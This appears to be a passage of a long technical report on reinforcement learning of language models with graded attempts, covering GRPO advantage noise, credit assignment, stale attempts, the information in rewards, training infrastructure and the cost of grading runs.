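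The drawback of partial credit is that GRPO can turn a trivial difference in scores into a large advantage, because it divides by their standard deviation. If seven attempts score 0.50 and one scores 0.52, the last gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as one correct answer among seven wrong ones. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports this problem in a model that recommends items to users. The reward was the share of up to 40 people who had named an item, and one person's vote could count for as much as all 40. One run broke down after about 850 steps, but another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of its lists, so this is a risk rather than the usual outcome.

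With an AI grader, a small difference in scores may also be pure error. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a grader's random errors carry over into the gap between an attempt's score and its group's mean, and can flip the sign of the advantage. If the errors are independent, normally distributed and as large as the real differences within a group of eight, an attempt that is truly one standard deviation above the mean gets a negative advantage about one time in seven. If the attempts are all equally good, their scores differ only because of errors, and GRPO scales those differences up to the same size as real ones, so a group with varied grades is not always useful for training.

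### One grade for every token

Even an accurate grade doesn't show which parts of an attempt earned it, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In the worked example, the two attempts that scored 0.2 had the wrong diagnosis but were also the only two in plain language, which is one of the rubric's criteria. The update makes all their tokens less likely, so it pushes the student away from both the wrong diagnosis and plain language.

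Repetition is the main way to separate useful choices from irrelevant ones. Over many groups, a choice that improves answers appears more often in the well-graded ones, so the pushes in its favour add up, while the pushes on irrelevant choices mostly cancel out. This can take many attempts. Suppose the student uses some technique in half of its attempts, and the technique raises its chance of success from 50% to 55%. Telling that effect apart from luck, by the usual standard of two standard errors, takes about 1,600 attempts. Training doesn't run a statistical test, but the same noise affects it.

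The original GRPO formula also averages over the tokens in each attempt, so each token in a 4,000-token failure gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 400-token failure. Training therefore does little to keep the student's failures short.

Another approach is to grade each step of the work. In *DeepSeekMath*, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised grades for its own step and every later one, so earlier mistakes don't lower its advantage. A student with 1.3 billion parameters did better with step grades than with one grade per answer. *TRCA* (2026) uses step-level scores for agents that take many actions, because these scores can distinguish between attempts that all failed. However, the grader has more chances to make a mistake because it has to judge many steps instead of one result.

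### Why old attempts lose their value

A developer can collect a teacher's written answers once and train many students on them. Grades are harder to reuse because they apply to what one version of one student wrote. As the student trains, it stops making some mistakes and starts making others, so grades for its old mistakes become less relevant.

*DeepSeekMath* compares two ways of training a student on its own correct answers. In one run, all the answers came from the student's starting version. In the other, the student kept generating new answers as it improved. The two runs did about equally well at first, when the student had hardly changed, but later the run with new answers was clearly ahead.

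In principle, a program can correct for the difference by weighting each old attempt by how much more or less likely the current student would be to write it. That weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens, so it can easily become very large. If the current student gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability just 1% higher than before, the product is about 21,000, and that one attempt would outweigh the rest of the batch. GRPO avoids this by treating each token's ratio separately and clipping it, but the correction is then only approximate.

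Language models seem to be unusually sensitive to such mismatches. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, reports that tiny numerical differences between the software that generates the attempts and the software that trains the student can make a run collapse. Earlier reinforcement learning systems for Atari games, by contrast, learned from large stores of old attempts without much trouble. The post tentatively suggests that a language model's parameters are already so finely adjusted that almost any slightly wrong update makes it worse. Developers therefore mostly generate a batch of attempts, grade it, update the student and start again. This is why Rezaei and colleagues needed sixteen new attempts and sixteen new grades on every pass through the same prompts.

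### How much information a grade contains

Information theory gives a limit on what all these grades can add up to. A pass-or-fail grade contains less information the easier it is to predict. If the student succeeds with probability p, the average is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

That gives 1 bit at a 50% success rate, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A rubric can give somewhat more. In the worked example, a quarter of the rewards are 0.2, half are 0.5 and a quarter are 0.8, which works out to 1.5 bits per reward.

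Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this idea to training. A policy-gradient update is the advantage multiplied by the sum of ∇ log p. That sum depends only on the student and the text it wrote, not on the grading criteria. So the update can't contain more information about what earns a good grade than the advantage does, and the advantage is a single number. Supervised fine-tuning supplies roughly one bit per token. When attempts run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning therefore supplies about a thousandth as much information per token.

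The grades provide little information in total. In one of Thinking Machines' experiments, a student made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems. At one bit per attempt, that is 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million attempts, or about two-thirds of a megabyte at the same rate.

If grades give the student so little information, a small number of parameters should be enough to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. The smallest add-on for a model with 8 billion parameters has about 3 million. Training only that add-on with answer checks taught the model school and competition maths as well as training the whole model did. The result fits the argument, though it doesn't measure how many bits the student absorbed.

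The limit applies to policy-gradient methods, but not to every way a student could learn from an attempt. A student that also learns to predict what it will observe could learn much more from each attempt, as in the experiments where students learned to predict a critic's comments.

### How a few bits can bring large gains

Students often improve a great deal within a few hundred updates, so the argument that grades can't achieve much is missing something. The title of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* shows how strongly some people put that argument.

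*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* suggests that what the bits are about matters more than how many there are. Most of the information in a written example concerns details that don't affect whether the answer is right, such as the choice between "so" and "therefore", while a grade is entirely about success. The post points out that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts usually works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a signal at every token. If only the number of bits mattered, fine-tuning should work far better.

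*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which training could change only thirteen numbers, 26 bytes in total, in a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning with answer checks raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same thirteen numbers reached only 83%. Twenty-six bytes are too few to hold a course in arithmetic. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed its style, perhaps by making its answers longer.

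The 15-point gain probably overstates the effect. Another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on GSM8K under a different set-up, so part of the gain may come from learning the expected format. Results on six maths tests, most of them harder than GSM8K, are more convincing. Training thirteen parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%, although the 40.3% and 55.2% figures come from earlier work.

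Smaller students gained less from tiny updates. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, changing sixteen numbers raised the average score from 32.7% to 37.1%, while full training raised it to 48.0%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems before. This evidence all comes from mathematics, and a student may have less hidden ability to draw on in other fields.

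A model can improve even when the rewards contain no information about which answers are right. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards to train two saved copies of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. One copy came from the end of its general training on web text, and the other from shortly after it had switched to more carefully chosen, task-focused data. Both trained on the same attempts with the same random rewards, sixteen times over. With attempts from the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier copy gained 2.9. With attempts from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 and the earlier copy gained 0.6.

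Mao and colleagues think that random rewards sometimes reinforce useful behaviour that the model was already close to using reliably. The results varied enormously between runs. One run went from 13.5% to 80%, but the averages show that this was unusual. Even so, an improvement after training on a teacher's grades doesn't prove that the grades caused it. Researchers can check by training a second copy of the student on random grades and seeing how much it improves.

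### Why the student has to succeed sometimes

If grades mostly select among things the student can already do, it matters what the student can do when it gets several tries. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over a set of tasks. For a single task with success rate p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A student that succeeds on 1% of attempts has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts (pass@16) and about a 63% chance in 100 (pass@100). A student that almost always fails on a single attempt can therefore still produce enough successes for training.

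*DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning improved its student's majority-vote answers but not its pass@k. The student became more likely to give correct answers it could already find, but didn't start solving many problems it couldn't solve before. This was an early experiment with a fairly small model. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that the narrow choice of questions and simple sampling method may explain the result, so it isn't evidence of a fixed limit.

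The limit is much firmer for a student that never succeeds. If p is zero and the grades are pass or fail, every attempt fails, so every advantage is zero and the student doesn't change, however many attempts the developer runs. Suppose a task requires a ten-digit code that the student has never been given. A random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right, and each "wrong" from the grader rules out only one code. Even if the teacher can produce the code, it can't practically pass it on through grades, whereas a single written example would contain the whole code.

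Results from OLMo-2 fit this. Copies saved early in its training barely improved, even when Mao and colleagues rewarded only correct answers. But the starting success rate doesn't fully predict how much a model will improve. Two copies that both started out solving 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with the same kind of training.

Developers usually deal with this by first giving the student examples to imitate. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes a stage of training on material similar to the target tasks, which raises the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to begin. Sometimes a few examples are enough. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) combined GRPO with as few as 128 worked examples.

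A rubric makes the requirement easier to meet because the student only has to satisfy some of the criteria some of the time. But if no attempt at the medical question had recommended the confirming test, the weight on that criterion would not have affected the update.

Tasks that are too hard for the student at first can also become solvable during training. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the questions went from equal grades to mixed ones as training progressed. Koyluoglu's own method therefore never permanently removes a difficulty level, and it occasionally retries the hardest problems to see whether the student has started to solve any.

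## The computing system that training on grades requires

Training on grades needs new attempts for every update, rather than a fixed file of them, because the student keeps changing. Some machines write the attempts, others grade them, and others adjust the student's parameters and send the new version back. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail such a system, which the company Prime Intellect used to train a 106-billion-parameter model on 60 machines. Each machine had eight GPUs, the processors that run and train most large models. The rewards came mainly from programs that check answers, with a language model giving a second opinion in mathematics and science, but the process is much the same when a language model does all the grading.

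### One batch from task to update

A batch starts in the task store, where each entry holds a prompt and whatever the grader needs, such as a reference answer, a rubric or a set of tests. A coordinating program, the orchestrator, picks 256 tasks and requests 16 attempts at each, or 4,096 in total. The orchestrator does little calculation and runs on an ordinary processor (CPU).

The generators are GPUs that hold a copy of the student and generate the student's attempts. Prime Intellect used 44 of its 60 machines for this. A generator needs memory for the student's parameters, usually two bytes each, and for a cache of intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. The cache grows with the length of each attempt and the number of attempts in progress.

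If a task involves tools, the student's commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and software, so that faulty or hostile code can't damage the machines around it. The grader scores each attempt when it ends. Once all sixteen attempts at a task have grades, the orchestrator can send the graded attempts to the trainer.

The trainer, which used the other 16 machines, needs much more memory per parameter than a generator. Besides the parameters, it stores the direction in which to change each one and running averages of past changes, so a common set-up takes about 16 bytes per parameter instead of two. A student with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes, before counting the memory for processing text. Senghaas and colleagues calculate that an attempt of 48,000 tokens adds about 18 gigabytes, even if the trainer keeps only one set of results per layer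 and recalculates the rest. The trainer's work is therefore spread over many GPUs with very fast links between them.

Finally, the new parameters have to reach the generators. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed this step in *RollArt*, a paper on a system that Alibaba uses. Copying a student with 32 billion parameters (61 gigabytes) to another cluster took 30 seconds over 200-gigabit Ethernet and 9 seconds over 400-gigabit InfiniBand, a faster kind of network. During an attempt, each exchange between the student and a sandbox is at most a few megabytes, so those connections need to be quick and reliable more than they need high capacity.

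| Part | Hardware | Memory | Network | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task store and orchestrator | CPUs | Little | Text | Fast enough to keep the generators busy |
| Generators | GPUs with fast memory | The student, plus a cache for every attempt in progress | A full copy of the student after each update | One token at a time in each attempt |
| Sandboxes | CPUs | Files and software for each task | Short messages, but large downloads at the start | Ideally milliseconds per command |
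| Grader | GPUs or an outside interface | The grader's parameters and cache | Text | Able to absorb bursts of finished attempts |
| Trainer | GPUs with very fast links | About eight times the student's size, plus results for each token | Constant exchange between GPUs | All tokens of an attempt in parallel |

### Why writing the attempts takes longest

Generation takes 50–80% of the time for each update, according to *DORA* (2026), which describes another training system. The student writes one token at a time, and the GPU must read the student's parameters from memory for each one. An 8-billion-parameter student takes up about 16 gigabytes. An Nvidia H800 GPU reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs about 5 milliseconds per token and at least two and a half minutes for an attempt of 32,000 tokens. The trainer is faster because the text already exists, so it can process all the tokens at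 once.

A generator can use each reading of the parameters for many attempts at once. Patiño, Rasul and colleagues (2026) had a student answer 64 prompts in *Distilling 100B+ Models 40x Faster with TRL*, a post from the AI company Hugging Face. This took 80 seconds with the prompts entered one by one and 1.9 seconds with them entered together. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found in *PipelineRL* that one GPU's output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous attempts, up to 128. So below that number, spreading the same attempts over twice as many GPUs hardly speeds them up.

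Uneven response lengths make this worse. In a synchronous system, the trainer waits for the whole batch, and the generators then wait for the updated student. In a large production run at Alibaba, the longest response in each batch was more than five times the average length. If every place on a generator handles one response per batch, and the longest response takes five times as long as the average, the places are empty 80% of the time.

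*DORA* argues that the longest attempts contain the reasoning that the student most needs to learn, so dropping the slow ones would be risky. Gao and colleagues use a milder version of this remedy, starting more attempts than they need and stopping the rest once enough have finished. This made generation up to 1.62 times faster in a test on mathematics.

### Sandboxes as a bottleneck

When the student uses tools, starting the sandboxes can also delay training. Gao and colleagues timed a synchronous system in which an 8-billion-parameter student learned to fix software bugs on 32 GPUs. Updates took 366 seconds on average, with 54% of that time spent on generation, 23% on training and 15% on starting the sandboxes. When some sandboxes failed to start properly, updates averaged 513 seconds, and start-up accounted for 78% of the time spent on bug-fixing attempts.

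Starting a sandbox is slow because hundreds download large software packages at once, which overloads the network and disks. In Alibaba's production run, this caused long start-up failures in 7 of 60 updates. Storing copies of the packages closer to the sandboxes raised the success rate above 99.99%.

Running commands can also be slow. Senghaas and colleagues ran more than 4,000 sandboxes at a time. With thousands of sandboxes on Kubernetes, the standard software for managing them, commands that should have taken milliseconds took up to 2.5 seconds because each one went through a central database. At that speed, an agent that issued one command in each of its 200 allowed turns would have spent more than eight minutes waiting. The team built a direct route to the sandboxes. They also aimed to fit 256 sandboxes on each machine, which works because most sit idle while the student is writing.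 If a sandbox broke down, they left that attempt out of the update so that the student wasn't penalised for a hardware fault.

*ProRL Agent* (2026) divides the job among three groups of workers. The first starts the sandboxes, a step that depends on disks and networks, and the second runs the student's attempts, which depends on GPUs. The third scores the results, which can take from a few milliseconds to several minutes for a full set of software tests. Because the groups work separately, a slow test doesn't stop other attempts from starting.

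### Training without waiting for the slowest attempt

An asynchronous system runs generation and training at the same time on separate GPUs. When an attempt finishes, it goes to the grader and then into a buffer, while the generator starts another attempt. The trainer takes a batch as soon as the buffer holds enough graded attempts.

Many of these systems also update the student in the middle of an attempt. The generators pause briefly, load the new parameters and continue the same text, so version 10 of the student may write the beginning of an attempt and version 12 the end. After an update, the cache still holds results from the old parameters. Some systems recalculate it, while others, including the one in *Olmo 3* (2025), keep it to save time. Piché and colleagues found that keeping the old cache made the text only slightly less typical of the current student.

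Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, and several other groups have measured the gains:

| Source | Student | Compared with | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piché and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Generating attempts for 32 updates at a time, then training on them | About 2 times |
| Fu and colleagues | Up to 32 billion | Synchronous systems with the same number of GPUs | Up to 2.77 times |
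| Senghaas and colleagues | 106 billion | The same system without updates in the middle of attempts | More than 2 times |
| Gao and colleagues | 32 billion | A synchronous system with several of the same improvements | 2.05 times |
| *Olmo 3* | Not stated for this test | Waiting for every attempt to finish before each update | Up to 4 times |

A speedup of about two times is reasonable to expect, though each group tested its own system and chose its own comparison. Piché and colleagues partly estimated their system's speed instead of running it on all 128 GPUs. Gao and colleagues also report a 1.31-fold gain over AReaL, but they wrote their own version of AReaL and allowed attempts to be only one version old, whereas Fu and colleagues recommend a looser limit for speed. However, Gao and colleagues ran their own system on a cheaper mix of GPUs.

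The gain also depends on the task. Piché and colleagues expect little benefit when all attempts have the same length, because no GPU then sits idle while a longer attempt finishes. verl, a widely used training framework, has an efficient synchronous design in which the same GPUs switch quickly between generation and training. slime, the framework used to train the GLM models, has a synchronous mode in which generation and training can share GPUs, and an asynchronous mode in which they use separate ones. According to *GLM-4.5* (2025), the asynchronous mode suits long agent tasks such as software engineering.

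### The price of stale attempts

In an asynchronous system, the trainer often learns from attempts that an older version of the student wrote. Fu and colleagues control this by limiting how far the generators can run ahead. The system starts a new attempt only if:

⌊(N − 1) ÷ B⌋ ≤ i + η

N is the number of attempts started so far, including the new one, B is the batch size, i is the student's version number and η is the permitted staleness in versions. The brackets mean rounding down. With batches of 1,000, version 10 of the student has learned from 10,000 attempts. If η is 4, the generators can start up to 15,000 in total, so up to 5,000 may be in progress or waiting. If η is 0, only the next 1,000 can be in progress or waiting, and the system becomes synchronous.

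Stale attempts also cause a problem for clipping, which stops an update from moving a token's probability too far from its value when the student wrote it. Suppose an old version gave a token a probability of 10% and the latest version gives it 20%. With the usual setting, the limits are 8% and 12%. A good grade can't make the token more likely, because its probability is already above the upper limit, but a bad grade can still make it less likely, which pulls the student back towards its older version. Fu and colleagues instead set the limits around the token's probability just before the update, which gives 16% and 24%. They then multiply the token's contribution to the update by 2 (20 ÷ 10), because the old version wrote that token half as often as the latest one would.

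The correction made a large difference for a student with 1.5 billion parameters. The student scored 42.0% on the 2024 AIME when it trained only on fresh attempts. With attempts up to four versions old, it scored 23.3% with ordinary clipping and 42.2% with the corrected version. With attempts up to eight versions old, it scored 35.7% with ordinary clipping and 41.0% with the corrected version. Ordinary clipping did better with the older attempts, which suggests that some of the difference is noise, but the corrected version scored clearly higher both times.

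Other developers set different limits. Senghaas and colleagues discarded an attempt if more than eight versions of the student had contributed to it. *Motif 3* (2026) labels every attempt with the version that wrote it and allows a lag of only one update. Gao and colleagues also chose a limit of one, because a limit of two sped up learning at first but slowed it slightly later.

Discarding stale attempts can distort what the student learns. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) notes that hard problems tend to need longer attempts, which go out of date while the student is still writing them, so a simple age limit may remove too many hard problems. Its method therefore fully counts the time an attempt waits in the buffer but gives less weight to the time spent writing it. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar bias at the start of a run. Short attempts finish first,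 so the first batches would contain too few long ones, and the student could learn a false connection between length and reward. The remedy was to generate several batches' worth of attempts before the first update.

Even with fresh attempts, numerical mismatches between the generating and training software can make a run collapse. Senghaas and colleagues found that such crashes could come several days into a run, and they ignored any token whose probability in the training software was less than half or more than five times its probability in the generating software.

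### Running the grader as a service

A developer can run the grader on its own GPUs or pay to use one through an outside interface. GPUs reserved for grading may sit idle most of the time because attempts finish in bursts. When Gao and colleagues reserved 4 of 32 GPUs for a 7-billion-parameter grader, average use of those four was only 7.4%. In a smaller test, they moved the grader to a shared service that provides GPUs on demand and gave its old GPUs to the generators. The time to generate and grade a batch fell from 158 to 77 seconds. Most of that gain probably came from doubling the number of generators, and the comparison doesn't count the shared service's GPUs. But the test shows how much reserving GPUs for grading can slow a small cluster. Sending an attempt to the service added only 0.01 seconds on average.

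The documentation for NeMo Gym, a toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA, explains how to connect a grader. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a report on one of NVIDIA's models, describes the toolkit's three kinds of server. An agent server runs each attempt, a model server generates the student's text, and a resource server calls the grader and calculates the reward.

In NVIDIA's example, the student learns not to refuse harmless requests, such as one asking how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. The grader can write up to 1,024 tokens and must end with one of two labels. The resource server gives a reward of 1 if the label means that the student complied, 0 if it means that the student refused and 0.5 if the server finds neither label. Small mistakes in reading the labels can ruin a run. For example, if the grader is told to write one label and the server searches for another, every attempt gets the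 same reward and the student learns nothing.

The grader also has to keep up. One of NVIDIA's sample configurations allows 64 calls at a time. Suppose each call takes 5 seconds and the batch has 4,096 attempts, as in Prime Intellect's run:

one call per attempt: 4,096 × 5 ÷ 64 = 320 seconds

one call for each of ten criteria: 40,960 × 5 ÷ 64 = 3,200 seconds

Prime Intellect's updates took about 1,500 seconds each. One grading call per attempt would easily finish in that time, but a ten-part rubric would make the grader the slowest part of the system. To keep up, the grader would have to handle about 137 calls at once, or roughly 1,640 a minute, which might exceed an outside provider's rate limit.

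The way the grader's server handles its queue can also cause delays. Patiño and colleagues put a teacher with 235 billion parameters, which needs more than 400 gigabytes of memory, on a separate server. Requests piled up because the server handled them one at a time, despite having spare capacity. Collecting requests for up to 5 milliseconds and processing them together cut the longest delays about tenfold. Their teacher returned token probabilities instead of grades, but requests to a grader can pile up in the same way.

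If calls start to time out, NVIDIA recommends sending fewer at once or adding capacity. Retrying immediately can make an overload worse, so programs usually wait longer after each failure. To handle server breakdowns, the system in *GLM-5* (2026) has each generator regularly signal that it is working. It removes any generator that becomes unhealthy and sends retries to others. The same method would work equally well for graders.

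A failed call to the grader shouldn't count as a grade. In NVIDIA's example, the server gives 0.5 both for an unclear verdict and for a call that never reached the grader, and the documentation advises developers to separate the two in new projects. GRPO scales up even small gaps between grades in a group, so if eight attempts all deserve 0 and one call fails, the 0.5 gives that attempt the same advantage as a single success would get. Recording failures as 0 would penalize good attempts at random. NeMo Gym's newer method records the failure in a separate file and saves the student's response, so the developer may be able to grade it later without generating it again.

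The grader can also change during a run. A developer that runs its own grader can keep it fixed, as Gao and colleagues assume in their design, but an outside provider may update or withdraw a model. If the new version grades every attempt one point lower, GRPO cancels out the change, provided that the same version grades the whole group. If the new version gives higher grades to shorter answers, the student's goal changes partway through training. The worst case is when both versions grade attempts in the same group, because the student then learns from differences between the graders as if they were differences in quality. Developers can reduce these risks by requesting a fixed version where the provider offers one and recording which version gave each grade.

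### What stored text avoids

Supervised fine-tuning on stored text needs little more than the trainer and a file. Before reinforcement learning, Senghaas and colleagues fine-tuned their model on existing datasets, many of which contained reasoning written by the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. All 512 GPUs in the cluster could train at once because none had to generate attempts. They also didn't have to wait for a sandbox or grader, or update any generators.

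The text also doesn't go stale, because it never depended on the student. After a crash, the developer can reload the last saved version of the student and continue from the same place in the file. Someone still had to generate the text, perhaps using sandboxes and graders to filter it, but only once, before training. The trainer still needs memory and fast links, and can need as much of both as in reinforcement learning.

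### Building the tasks

A developer that trains on grades also needs tasks for the student to attempt, and often environments to attempt them in. An environment has to respond quickly, survive crashes, keep the student from escaping and resist attempts to exploit it. Patel and AJ (2025) say in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, that setting up reinforcement learning takes much larger engineering teams than setting up pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text.

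*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes how an automated project called SWE-rebench builds programming tasks. The project started with 450,000 proposed code changes from the website GitHub and kept those that fixed a well-described problem and came with tests. A language model then worked out how to install each piece of software, and the project ran the tests before and after the fix. It kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, the fix made every failing test pass, and nothing else broke. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes.

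Other environments take more manual work. Kourabi and Patel report that more than 35 companies build environments for AI developers, and that imitations of shopping and delivery sites cost about $20,000 each. For professional tasks, developers hire doctors, lawyers and finance specialists to design the problems and write solutions and rubrics. In these fields, a language model can grade the student's work instead of software tests, but someone still has to decide what the student should attempt and what counts as doing it well. Unlike grades, these environments remain useful when the student changes, so developers reuse them to train later models.

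## What a training run costs

Each attempt adds to two costs, the student's computing and the grading. The following hypothetical budget assumes 1,000 updates, with 64 tasks per update and 16 attempts at each task.

| Quantity | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Graded attempts | 64 × 16 × 1,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Tokens the student writes | 6,000 per attempt | 6.1 billion |
| Tokens the grader reads | 8,000 per attempt | 8.2 billion |
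| Tokens the grader writes | 500 per attempt | 0.5 billion |

The grader reads the student's 6,000 tokens plus 2,000 for the task, the rubric and the instructions. The number of grades is realistic, since Rezaei and colleagues needed about 1.0 million for each medical run. One call grades all the criteria, as in their runs. Grading ten criteria in separate calls could multiply the bill by ten.

### The grading bill at current prices

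Providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for those it writes. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, and OpenAI's *Flagship models* gives the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. With either as the grader, the bill is:

8,192 million × $8 + 512 million × $40 (both per million) = $65,536 + $20,480 = $86,016

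That is 8.4 cents per grade. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.1's prices as $10 and $50, which would have brought the total to about $107,500.

Open-weight models are cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of such models, ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 46 points on a general index of ability, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 33. The Kimi prices below come from Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026), and the DeepSeek prices from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026). The last column assumes each attempt is an agent session of 100,000 tokens, so the grader reads 102,000.

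| Grader | Price per million tokens (read / written) | Bill for 6,000-token attempts | Bill for 100,000-token sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $86,000 | $856,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | $43,000 | $428,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2 / $10 | $21,500 | $214,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 / $0.60 | $1,500 | $16,000 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | $1,100 | $53,500 |

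Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest model, costs more than V4.1 Flash in the last column because its prices rise fivefold for prompts over 100,000 tokens. Trimming each session by a few thousand tokens would cut Haiku's cost to about $10,500. DeepSeek doubles its prices during peak hours, which its *Models & Pricing* defines as seven hours each weekday. A run that continues around the clock would therefore cost about 21% more than the off-peak figure, or $1,900 for the shorter attempts.

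A frontier grader could easily cost more than this. Solvimon estimates that recent Claude models divide the same text into roughly 30% more tokens than earlier ones, which could bring the Fable total to about $112,000. Five hundred tokens per grade also leaves little room for reasoning, which providers charge for like any other text the model writes. If Fable wrote 5,000 tokens per grade, the total would be $270,000.

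Discounts for slower responses are hard to use in this kind of training, because each update to the student has to wait for the teacher's grades. Anthropic halves its prices for batches of requests that don't need an immediate answer, and Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing* lists the batch price for Kimi K3.1 Pro at 60% of the standard one. OpenAI takes 30% off if it has two hours to respond and 40% off if it has eight. If each of the 1,000 updates waited two hours, the waits would add up to 83 days. These discounts suit a developer who is collecting a teacher's written answers, because nothing has to wait for them.

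Prompt caching fits better because all sixteen attempts at a task share the same instructions and rubric. If these come first in the prompt, the provider can process them once and reuse the result. Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store text for five minutes and $0.20 per million to reread it. With 2,000 shared tokens, caching would save nearly $15,000 of the $86,000 if each attempt reaches the grader before the stored copy expires.

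### The student's computing

To write a token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, which is a parameter that it uses for that token. A model with N active parameters therefore needs about 2N operations. Training on a token takes about 6N, because the trainer runs the model over the text (2N) and then works backwards to find how each parameter should change (4N). For a student with 32 billion active parameters:

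writing: 2 × 32 billion × 6.144 billion ≈ 0.4 × 10²¹ operations

training: 6 × 32 billion × 6.144 billion ≈ 1.2 × 10²¹ operations

total ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ operations

An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If the trainer achieves 40% of that and the generators, which spend much of their time reading from memory, achieve 10%, the run takes about 1,900 GPU-hours. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) puts most hourly rates for a single H100 between $2 and $7 and cites a median of about $3.39. At that median, the student's computing costs $6,500. Amazon charges $5.97 per GPU-hour for reserved blocks of H100s, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which would raise the cost to $11,400. These rates can change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise.

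With agent sessions of 100,000 tokens, the same formula gives 2.6 × 10²² operations, or about 32,000 GPU-hours and $108,000. This counts every token as written by the student, although much of a real session is tool output. But the formula leaves out the computation that relates each token to all earlier ones, which grows with session length. For sandboxes, OpenAI charges $0.03 for 20 minutes of a container with 1 GB of memory and $0.12 for one with 4 GB, so a million sessions of that length would add about $31,000 or $123,000.

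### Renting the grader or running it

A developer can avoid the per-token prices by running an open-weight grader on its own or rented GPUs. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, but according to DeepSeek (2026), only 8 billion are active when it reads text and 16 billion when it writes. Grading the shorter attempts would take about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth of what the much smaller student needs.

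All 552 billion parameters still have to fit in GPU memory. Yotta Labs puts the files at about 510 gigabytes and says the model needs a machine with eight GPUs. With H100s at $3.39 an hour each, that machine costs $27 an hour, so it is cheaper than DeepSeek's own interface only if the run takes less than about 68 hours. To finish in that time, the grader would have to process about 33,000 tokens a second, which would take less than a tenth of the machine's peak arithmetic speed. In a slower run, the developer would be paying for the machine to sit idle for longer.

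Kimi K3.1 Pro is far more demanding to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, so grading would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ operations, slightly more than generating all the attempts and training on them. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Few developers would set that up to save part of a $21,500 bill, though they might do it to have a grader that doesn't change or to get its token probabilities.

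### Published runs

Real runs suggest that $6,500 is a minimum for the student's computing. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* in 2025 that training R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. About 101,000 of those hours went into R1-Zero, which trained on 5.3 million attempts. With the same GPU time per attempt, the budget's million attempts would take 19,500 GPU-hours instead of 1,900, and cost $66,000 at $3.39 an hour. R1-Zero should need more computing per attempt than the budget's student, because it has slightly more active parameters and its attempts grew well past 6,000 tokens. The rest of the gap probably comes from idle time while GPUs wait for others to finish, and from other work not included in a count of operations.

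Prime Intellect's run supports the same conclusion. Each update took its 480 GPUs about 1,500 seconds to process 4,096 attempts. That is about 200 GPU-hours, or roughly 50,000 GPU-hours for a million attempts. The Chinese company MiniMax reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800 GPUs, which cost $534,700 to rent. These runs relied mainly on programs to check answers, so the figures include little or no grading by a large model.

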